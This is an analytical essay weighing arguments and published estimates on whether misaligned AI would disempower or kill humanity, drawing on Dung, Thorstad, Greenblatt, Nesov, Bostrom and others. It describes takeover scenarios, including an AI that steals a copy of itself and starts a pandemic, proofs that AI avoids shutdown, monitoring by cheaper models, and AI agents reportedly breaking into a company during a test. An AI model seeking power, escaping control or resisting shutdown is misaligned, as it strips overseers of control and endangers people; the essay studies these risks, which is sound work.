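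### Will AI become powerful enough?

Dung doesn't think AI would need to be superintelligent to disempower humanity. It might be enough for AI to surpass people in a few areas that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Developers need far more computing power to train a leading model than to run it, so whoever could train such an AI could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. People might also give it control of important infrastructure for the sake of efficiency. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar danger from millions of AI systems that are each only about as intelligent as a person but together run much of the economy and many weapons.

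Dung bases his date on the steady improvement of AI models as developers train them with more computing power. He cites a projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow about ten billionfold between 2025 and 2100. He concedes that a nuclear war could halt progress, and tells readers to lower their confidence accordingly. Sceptics have replied that larger models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Such problems might delay powerful AI by decades, but they would have to last much longer to protect humanity for good. Progress since GPT-4, Dung's leading example, has made it harder to believe that AI will stop improving soon.

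Whether people could defend themselves is much less certain. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) observes that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It succeeds partly because its developer does no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI. Better security at the company and the laboratories would have made each step harder. Developers could also use fast, inexpensive models to read everything a more advanced system wrote. By the time a superintelligence existed, it might have to overcome billions of other capable AI agents as well as people.

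Humanity could still lose, but these points show how much Dung's definition of capability obscures. Someone can be 99 per cent sure that AI will surpass people at science by 2100 but much less sure that it would beat every defence.

### Will anyone stop it from being built?

Dung gives two reasons why someone would build such an AI. Companies and armies have strong incentives to make AI as powerful as possible, even if none of them wants an AI that could disempower humanity. The ability to build it would also spread, as computing power becomes cheaper and because new methods are hard to keep secret. If small groups of citizens could eventually build AGI, even strict surveillance might not stop all of them. He thinks a ban would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, which require large, visible projects and contribute little to economic growth.

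Cappelen and colleagues add that a ban would have to last for thousands of years. A ban on systems more powerful than today's would be hard to define. Stricter versions would outlaw machine learning, or even programming languages. Governments might be able to enforce a less drastic restriction by monitoring the specialised chips used to train large models.

They think an accident could persuade governments to act, but only if it was big enough to frighten people without destroying them, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could fix. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant injured nobody but did a great deal to discourage reactor building in the United States, whereas cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them. A safety system that prevented a disaster might do harm in the long run. If it stopped an AI from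 destroying a city in 2030, people might see no need for a ban, and a stronger AI might get past the same system in 2040.

Events in 2026 provide some evidence on this premise. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September, after further incidents, paused training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said in an interview quoted by Cappelen and colleagues that there was no emergency of the kind that makes industries give up profits. But in September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for companies and countries to coordinate on the speed of AI progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

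So companies will sometimes slow down, and accidents can make them do it. But OpenAI paused only its own work and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, as people do when they think an accident came from a fixable flaw. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. For Dung's second premise to be false, restraint would have to last for more than 70 years and cover everyone able to build such an AI. A few months of pauses are weak evidence either way about whether that will happen, though they do count against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible.

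### Will some of it be misaligned?

Dung thinks alignment is difficult because designers have to specify what they want without leaving out anything important, and then make sure the AI still pursues it in situations unlike its training. They now do this largely by trial and error. He argues that they could not correct an AI that had already disempowered them, so they would have to succeed on the first attempt.

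Every developer would also have to succeed. Suppose 100 developers each build one sufficiently powerful AI, and each has a 99 per cent chance of aligning it. If these chances are independent, all 100 succeed with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

and at least one fails with a probability of 63 per cent. This makes premise 3 look very secure, but it makes premise 1 harder to satisfy. If 99 aligned AI systems were already helping people to defend themselves, the one misaligned system would have to overcome them too. An AI that could have taken over if it had been the first might be incapable of it, in Dung's sense, as the hundredth. Dung considers the possibility that an aligned AI would restrain later ones. He replies that alignment would have to be fairly easy, that methods tested on weaker systems would have to work on stronger ones, and that the first developer would have to be responsible.

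One critic of Dung thinks people could align increasingly capable AI step by step, starting with a system about as capable as themselves, which would help to align a slightly better one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the AI systems people can safely study are unlike the first one that could kill everyone, just as tests on Earth cannot fully prepare a spacecraft for Mars. Kraus doubts that the difference would be so sharp. If AI improved gradually, each generation might be similar enough to the previous one for the old methods to remain useful.

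An unaligned AI could also be harmless, for example if it cared only about obscure mathematics or left for space and never returned. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the danger would remain, because a company whose AI had left the planet would build another one that stayed. Developers want AI that pursues goals in the world on behalf of some people, often in competition with others, so they will keep discarding the kinds that would ignore humanity.

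### Will a misaligned AI try to take over?

Dung's fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI will try to disempower humanity once it believes that it can, that doing so would be useful, and that it would lose little by its own standards.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks this kind of argument conflates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

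He examines two attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the universe consists of separate regions, and an AI adds up the value it assigns to each. Suppose that nothing that happens in the human region could change its value to the AI by more than *c*. If *U* is the total value of a plan, the AI's best plans will all take resources from that region whenever some way of stripping it satisfies

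U(strip the region) > U(leave it alone) + *c*

This is the weak preference Greenblatt's critics described, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Thorstad replies that the result follows from how the model represents caring. The AI in the model cannot follow a rule against harming people, and it cannot value each additional galaxy less than the last. The model also does not specify how much weight the AI gives each region. If developers gave the human region a high weight, the same reasoning would lead the AI to bring resources from elsewhere to people.

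The other proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns AI systems that learn from rewards. They show that if one choice leaves more options open than another, it will be the better choice under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Shutdown leaves no options, so most such systems would avoid it. Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Developers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. Dreamland offers the most options, so by the same reasoning most AI systems would choose to go there. That would give developers an easy way to make AI safe, unless the conclusion is absurd because an AI would see that the states are all much alike. In that case, counting states was a poor guide to what an AI would do.

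These objections work well against the proofs, but Dung does not rely on the proofs. Some of Thorstad's remedies also assume what premise 3 denies. For example, he suggests that developers could have an AI multiply the value of each action by the probability that people would consider it morally acceptable. That would help only if developers knew how to make an AI reliably follow such a rule.

His bank example is a stronger objection to premise 4, since an AI with scruples might find power useful and still not take it. But the scruples would have to be strong. An AI with minimal concern for humans could take over and still keep everyone alive, so the slight concern that might prevent extinction does almost nothing to prevent a takeover.

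Dung gives more weight to the possibility that AI minds, like human ones, will have many competing drives that might restrain one another. He accepts that this would weaken the argument, but he sees no reason to expect the result to be friendly to humans. He also suspects that training with rewards tends to produce systems that pursue a single goal more strictly than people do.

### Would AI systems gain more by compromise?

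Critics of Dung also question whether a takeover would be worth the trouble. If AI improves smoothly, no single system may ever be stronger than everyone else combined. War is destructive and might end in defeat, so parties who can negotiate usually do better by dividing what they would have fought over. Economic models of war predict this even for parties who don't care about each other. AI systems could become far richer than people by working lawfully, and they might want strong property rights to protect themselves from newer AI systems. Similarly, working adults don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because they expect to be old one day.

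A simple bargaining model shows what such a compromise would be worth to humans. Let *p* be the AI systems' chance of winning a war for all resources, and let *a* and *h* be the losses that the AI systems and humans would suffer from fighting, as shares of those resources. The AI systems will accept any settlement that gives them at least *p* − *a*, and humans will accept any that gives them at least 1 − *p* − *h*. If both sides agree about *p*, there is always a settlement that both will accept.

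AI systems and humans might fail to reach a settlement because they disagree about who would win a war. In an example from the discussion of Dung's paper, AI systems believe they have a 99 per cent chance of winning, while humans believe their own chance is 50 per cent. Together, the two sides then demand 149 per cent of what they are fighting over, less the costs of war, *a* and *h*. They can settle only if *a* and *h* add up to at least 49 per cent, which means the war would have to destroy about half of what they were fighting over. People have little experience of fighting AI, so a mistake of this size is plausible.

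Even if nobody makes a mistake, the most humans can obtain is 1 − *p* + *a*. As AI systems grow stronger, *p* approaches 1 and *a* approaches zero, so humanity's share approaches zero. Humans could do better by making an agreement early, while they are still strong, but they would need some assurance that AI systems would honour it later. One participant compared humans in this position to landlords after a communist revolution, who had consumed a great deal and produced little, and who lost everything.

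The case for compromise is therefore a good objection to the prediction of war, but a much weaker one to the prediction that humans will lose nearly all their power. One defender imagines AI systems owning 99.99 per cent of the universe while every human is many times richer than today, and objects only when people call this a catastrophe without explaining what they mean by the term. Dung replied to a critic that by disempowerment he mainly meant extinction or perpetual oppression, and accepted that someone who expected AI to compromise could think a milder loss of power much more likely than either.

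### How the probabilities combine

Even a plausible chain of premises can lead to a doubtful conclusion. If each of Dung's five premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

For the argument to be 95 per cent likely to hold, each of its five premises would need a probability of about 99 per cent. Treating the fifth as certain helps only a little, since if the other four are each 90 per cent likely, the argument is 66 per cent likely to hold.

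Cappelen and colleagues do the same calculation with their survival stories. They multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the previous ones have failed:

| Chance that each survival story succeeds | Probability that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 6.25 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

They conclude that the danger is significant, at least 5 per cent, because the difficulties they describe make 90 per cent an unreasonable figure for every story. Someone who gives extremely powerful AI a 20 per cent chance would have to be at least 75 per cent sure of surviving it to keep the total risk below 5 per cent. But their model supports near certainty of disempowerment only if nearly every story is almost sure to fail.

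A chain of premises gives only a minimum, however, because humanity could lose power in other ways. Dung mentions people who might use AI to seize control or to kill everyone. Humans might also lose influence gradually without any takeover. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 40 per cent, and the chance of gradual but permanent loss if there is no takeover is 50 per cent. The total is then

0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 70 per cent

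Separate routes to disempowerment can raise its total probability well above that of any single route, but they don't easily make it nearly certain. With the same chance of takeover, the total reaches 95 per cent only if gradual loss has a 92 per cent chance in the cases without a takeover.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that a small risk accumulates if it never goes away. Human overseers make mistakes, shutdown switches fail, and each new generation of AI may be dangerous until safety methods catch up. If the chance of permanent disempowerment were 0.1 per cent every year, the cumulative chance would be only about 7 per cent by 2100, but 95 per cent after 3,000 years. This is the easiest way to argue that disempowerment is nearly inevitable without being nearly certain of any more specific claim. But it assumes that the yearly risk never falls towards zero, and people who controlled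 aligned superintelligences might be able to make it fall. If a society can lock in its goals for millions of years, it can do so with humans in charge.

### Published estimates

Greenblatt has put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40 per cent. This estimate excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deal. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that a takeover would have a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average.

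He builds these figures from three dangers. He starts with his 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have some motive to keep people alive, allows for the ways it could fail, and arrives at about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. Some AI systems might not want rapid industrial expansion anyway. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. An active wish to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, adds about a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, he expects the struggle for power to kill a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die:

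0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51 per cent

In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 per cent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. He didn't make clear whether the second figure covered industrial expansion alone, for which his earlier extinction estimate was 15 per cent. If it did, his estimate of the total chance of extinction after a takeover would rise to about a third.

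In the same comment he gave a 35 per cent chance that AI systems would care enough about people to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He gave a 75 per cent chance that others would offer the AI systems enough to spend that much, provided the systems cared about such trades and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent and those conditions held, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one was true, almost the same as his original 85. But he accepts that they are linked, since both depend on how common kindness is among intelligent beings. The commenter he was answering thought he was too hopeful about trade, because some buyers might prefer people to be stored as scans.

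Nesov first estimated a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of a good outcome, which leaves 78 per cent for permanent disempowerment. In early 2026 he estimated a 15 to 30 per cent chance of extinction and said that permanent disempowerment was perhaps 90 per cent of the remainder. This leaves 7 to 8.5 per cent for a good outcome, up from 2 per cent.

In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction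 or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

Levin says this means that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. That figure follows if a takeover has a 37 per cent chance and about half of humanity dies in the middle group of outcomes, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89 per cent. On that reading, he counts a case as a takeover only if more than 1 per cent of people die, so a bloodless takeover that left humanity comfortable but powerless would be counted among his good outcomes.

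Yudkowsky is the most pessimistic. According to Kraus, he told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Yudkowsky's book with Soares makes a claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so the figure implies he is also nearly certain that someone will. Kraus considers such confidence premature while nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or how the world will change before superintelligence is built.

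Surveys of experts are of limited help here. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question specified that humans had failed to control AI. Because the question combines the two outcomes, the answers don't show how likely the researchers thought it was that humans would survive but be disempowered. Some researchers may also have left out disempowerment in which humans live comfortably, because it didn't seem severe.

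The table shows the estimates as percentages on the same scale. Greenblatt's figures combine his 40 per cent chance of takeover with his original estimates of what would follow.

| | Extinction | Survival without power | Humans keep a substantial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, first estimate | 20 | 78 | 2 |
| Nesov, early 2026 | 15–30 | 63–77 | 7–9 |
| Greenblatt | 10 | 30 or slightly more | just under 60 |
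| Levin | up to 29, including cases with a few survivors | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Yudkowsky | close to 99.5 | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| AI researchers, median | 5 for extinction and disempowerment together | no separate figure | no separate figure |

Only Nesov and Yudkowsky think humanity is nearly certain to lose its future, and they disagree about whether people will be alive afterwards. Nesov and Greenblatt give fairly similar chances of extinction. They differ mainly about what happens if no AI seizes power. If Greenblatt is right that the chance of a takeover is 40 per cent, Nesov's total of about 92 per cent can be right only if humans lose nearly everything in about 87 per cent of the cases without a takeover. Greenblatt thinks humans would probably keep control in those cases, or choose successors they approved of.

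## How bad would survival without power be?

Suppose Nesov is right, and humanity lives on in comfort with a billionth of the reachable resources. People who agreed on every fact about this future could still disagree about whether it was a disaster or a lucky escape, depending largely on whether they think it matters that people who could have existed never will.

If each of the 4 × 10²⁰ stars in the endowment could support only as many people as the Earth does now, together they would support about 3 × 10³⁰ people at a time. A billionth of the endowment, humanity's share, would support 400 billion times the present population. But someone who thinks that every additional good life makes the world better by the same amount would count all the lives that the rest could have supported as a loss, and no improvement in the survivors' comfort would make up for it on that view.

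*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls this way of counting the impersonal perspective. On what it calls the person-affecting perspective, only the interests of existing people matter, and distant galaxies are valuable only if they improve those people's lives. The critic who compared disempowerment to a knife's edge took a similar view, and would not see it as a tragedy if 90 per cent of the galaxy went to alien purposes and 10 per cent to human flourishing, even if ten times as many happy people could otherwise have existed. The critic's reason was that guarantees for living people matter more than creating new people. Minimal concern would provide far less than a tenth of the galaxy, but the same reason applies even to a billionth.

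A strict person-affecting view also makes it hard to object to disempowerment being permanent. People born a million years into AI rule would never have existed without it, so if their lives were worth living, disempowerment would not have made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and many treat it as a reason to doubt the person-affecting view.

The case for counting future people doesn't always depend on settling other galaxies. *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay by the Swedish mathematician Häggström, quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. That implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. A steady population of eight billion, each living for a century, would reach that number on Earth alone in about 125 million years. Extinction would prevent all those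 lives, but disempowerment might not prevent any, so Nesov needs the much larger numbers that only the galaxies could support to show that disempowerment is nearly as bad.

### Could AI minds make up for the loss?

So far, the comparison treats galaxies that AI systems control as worthless. Let *h* be the share of resources that humanity keeps, and let *v* be the value that AI systems create with the rest, as a fraction of what humans would have created with it. Disempowerment then loses this fraction of the future's value:

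(1 − *h*)(1 − *v*)

If *h* is a billionth and *v* is zero, almost everything is lost. If *v* is 0.9, the loss is about a tenth. If *v* is greater than 1, the future is better with AI systems in charge. If they fill the galaxies with suffering, *v* is negative and the outcome is worse than losing everything.

Some prominent people in AI think *v* could be high. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The New York Times reported that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against future digital minds.

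Yudkowsky and Soares cite both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to their book. They say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. But they expect *v* to be very low if developers rush, because a superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. It would also probably take resources that more tolerant civilisations could have used. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns humans and young alien civilisations for fuel, then fills galaxy after galaxy with intricate puppet shows, no two alike, that have no audience and no value to anyone.

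These arguments work better against an AI with alien goals than against the AI systems Nesov expects, which resemble strange artificial humans. If AI systems absorbed enough from human writing to spare people, they might also have absorbed some concern for friendship, curiosity or the happiness of others. Anyone who finds the argument for disempowerment plausible for this reason should be less sure that *v* is close to zero. Nesov allows for this in a note to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, where he counts AI minds as part of the future of humanity if people within that future would endorse them on reflection, and excludes only those too alien to qualify.

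### Would the survivors be free?

Dependence on AI systems might also be bad in itself, even if humanity's share were large and people's lives were good. This objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party). *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that republicans recognize a kind of unfreedom that other theories overlook, in which people live mostly without interference but remain subject to someone else's power.

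Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary republican philosopher, says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the people affected have no effective way to contest it. The powerful party can dominate without ever interfering.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but can take it away at any time. Sparrow argues that people would still lack control over an AI that consulted them before acting and followed their wishes, because citizens' control over a government ultimately rests on their ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that the AI would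 never want to harm people would not satisfy him, because it would still have the power to do so. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that Pettit requires citizens to have "equally shared control" over those in power, which is difficult when the ruler is far more capable than they are.

Once AI systems had made humans harmless and needed nothing from them, humans would fail Pettit's test about as badly as anyone could, because they could not revoke or renegotiate the arrangement they lived under.

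The arrangement would be little better if people had agreed to it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines "happy slaves" who let an AGI choose their dinner, their partners and their votes because they are tired of making decisions. If they could not later withdraw their consent, it would not protect them from domination.

Sparrow's argument is an objection to nearly every future that contains superintelligence. Nesov assumes that if humanity lasts, it will live under superintelligent government even if people solve alignment completely. By Sparrow's argument, people would then be dominated even if they owned every galaxy. Sparrow accepts this and says it gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. But for anyone who expects superintelligence anyway, domination is a weaker reason to prefer one outcome to another, though Pettit allows that it comes in degrees.

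In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) points out that the same reasoning would oblige people to hope that God does not exist, since they could not control whether a perfectly good God interfered in their lives either. He concludes that complete freedom is not worth wanting. In his example, a decadent future humanity decides to wipe out alien civilisations, and its AI stops it. He considers that future better than one in which the AI cannot act against human wishes. Parents dominate young children too, and Luck thinks people should want only as much freedom as still lets a good ruler step in when that is right.

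Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would be such a ruler, and an AI with minimal concern certainly would not be. It would put its own aims first and control people mainly to protect its resources, whereas good parents use their power for the child's sake and give it up as the child grows. His reply therefore defends some kinds of aligned superintelligence but does little to defend permanent disempowerment. Most people who object to being dominated would still prefer it to death.

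### What should the public hear?

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, the commenter who accused Soares of misleading people about death also found his claim that they will die suspiciously convenient, because Soares cares most about the cosmic endowment and the claim may win over people who do not. The commenter argued that a speaker should check such convenient claims especially carefully.

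Soares answered that he meant death in the ordinary sense, with people's bodies "consumed in an omnicidal fire". He accepted that stranger things might follow, such as aliens restoring the dead, but saw no need to mention them in a warning. Most people say they believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding a qualification. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity but a weaker one to the charge of carelessness, because Soares had confirmed earlier in the discussion that he did not think much about how many people would die.

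Ambiguous terms make such disputes worse. One reader of the same discussion had assumed that nearly everyone there expected extinction. After finding otherwise, the reader no longer knew whether "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of any bad outcome.

Nesov has observed that "surviving" and "doomed to permanent disempowerment" can describe the same future. On his first estimate, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a 98 per cent chance of losing nearly everything it might have had. Either figure alone, though accurate, would badly mislead an audience.

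He also thinks the two descriptions distort forecasts. People who want to believe that humanity will survive may exaggerate the chance of disempowerment, while people who doubt that AI systems would share with the powerless may underestimate the chance of a good future. He suggests that forecasters try ruling out disempowerment. Optimists about survival must then claim that humans will get a large share, and sceptics about sharing must predict extinction. If either group finds its new forecast hard to believe, it has probably been using disempowerment as a comfortable middle option.

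### Is it worth waiting?

Whether to count future people or only those alive now matters most in deciding how long humanity should delay superintelligence. Nesov would accept a wait of 1,000 years, which would lose about a five-millionth of the endowment. If his 2 per cent chance of a good outcome is a chance of keeping the whole endowment, the wait would be worthwhile as long as it raised that chance by more than four billionths. Even with a 10 per cent risk that another disaster would end civilisation during the wait, the chance would only have to rise from 2 to just over 2.2 per cent.

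But everyone now alive would die during those 1,000 years. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when

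(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. He has since stressed that the calculation shows when life expectancy rises, and does not mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable.

In this model, survival without power would count as a success if the AI systems gave people the medicine. Nesov expects that they would, because it would take hardly any resources. On his first estimate, building superintelligence would give each living person an average of 1,120 years (80 per cent of 1,400) instead of 40. His forecast therefore strongly opposes a delay if only living people count, but supports a very long one if future people count equally.

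Yudkowsky and Soares deny this conflict, saying in their supplement that backing off from superintelligence is best both for people alive today and for the long-term future. That follows from their view of the risk, since Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 per cent is above Bostrom's limit. But the conflict is real if AI systems would probably care slightly about humans.

Short delays can benefit even people who are alive today. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. If superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would be worthwhile if safety research reduced that chance by about two percentage points. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases he favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before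 deploying it fully.

Nesov doubts that people who appeal to the lives of those alive today are serious, because so few of them sign up for cryonics. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. But someone can want to live and still expect cryonics to fail. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* doubted that a reconstructed mind would be the same person, and worried that storage might fail during a period of upheaval. Nesov replied that the containers lose only about 1 per cent of their liquid nitrogen a day and need topping up every few days at most. This answered much of the worry about storage, but the commenter remained unsure whether the revived mind would be the same person.

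Häggström objects that Bostrom considers little except how long and how well existing people live, whereas many people, including Häggström, also care about future generations. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A vote would be a good way to find out whether people share his priorities, although a long delay would also affect dying people who had voted against it.

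Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also acknowledges in the paper that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they reduce existential risk.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that moderate disagreements about how many people a takeover would kill should not change what most people do. He thinks it matters little in practice whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people on average, or whether its chance of causing extinction is 10 or 90 per cent. Christiano similarly considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. This argument is convincing for anyone who cares mainly about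 the long run, because humanity would lose nearly all of the endowment in a takeover even if people survived.

The argument is less convincing for someone who cares only about people alive today. With Greenblatt's 40 per cent chance of takeover, his two figures for extinction become overall risks of 4 and 36 per cent. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and everyone who avoids extinction gets the long life in Bostrom's model, any delay would shorten people's lives on average when the overall risk is 4 per cent. With a risk of 36 per cent, the best delay would be about six years.
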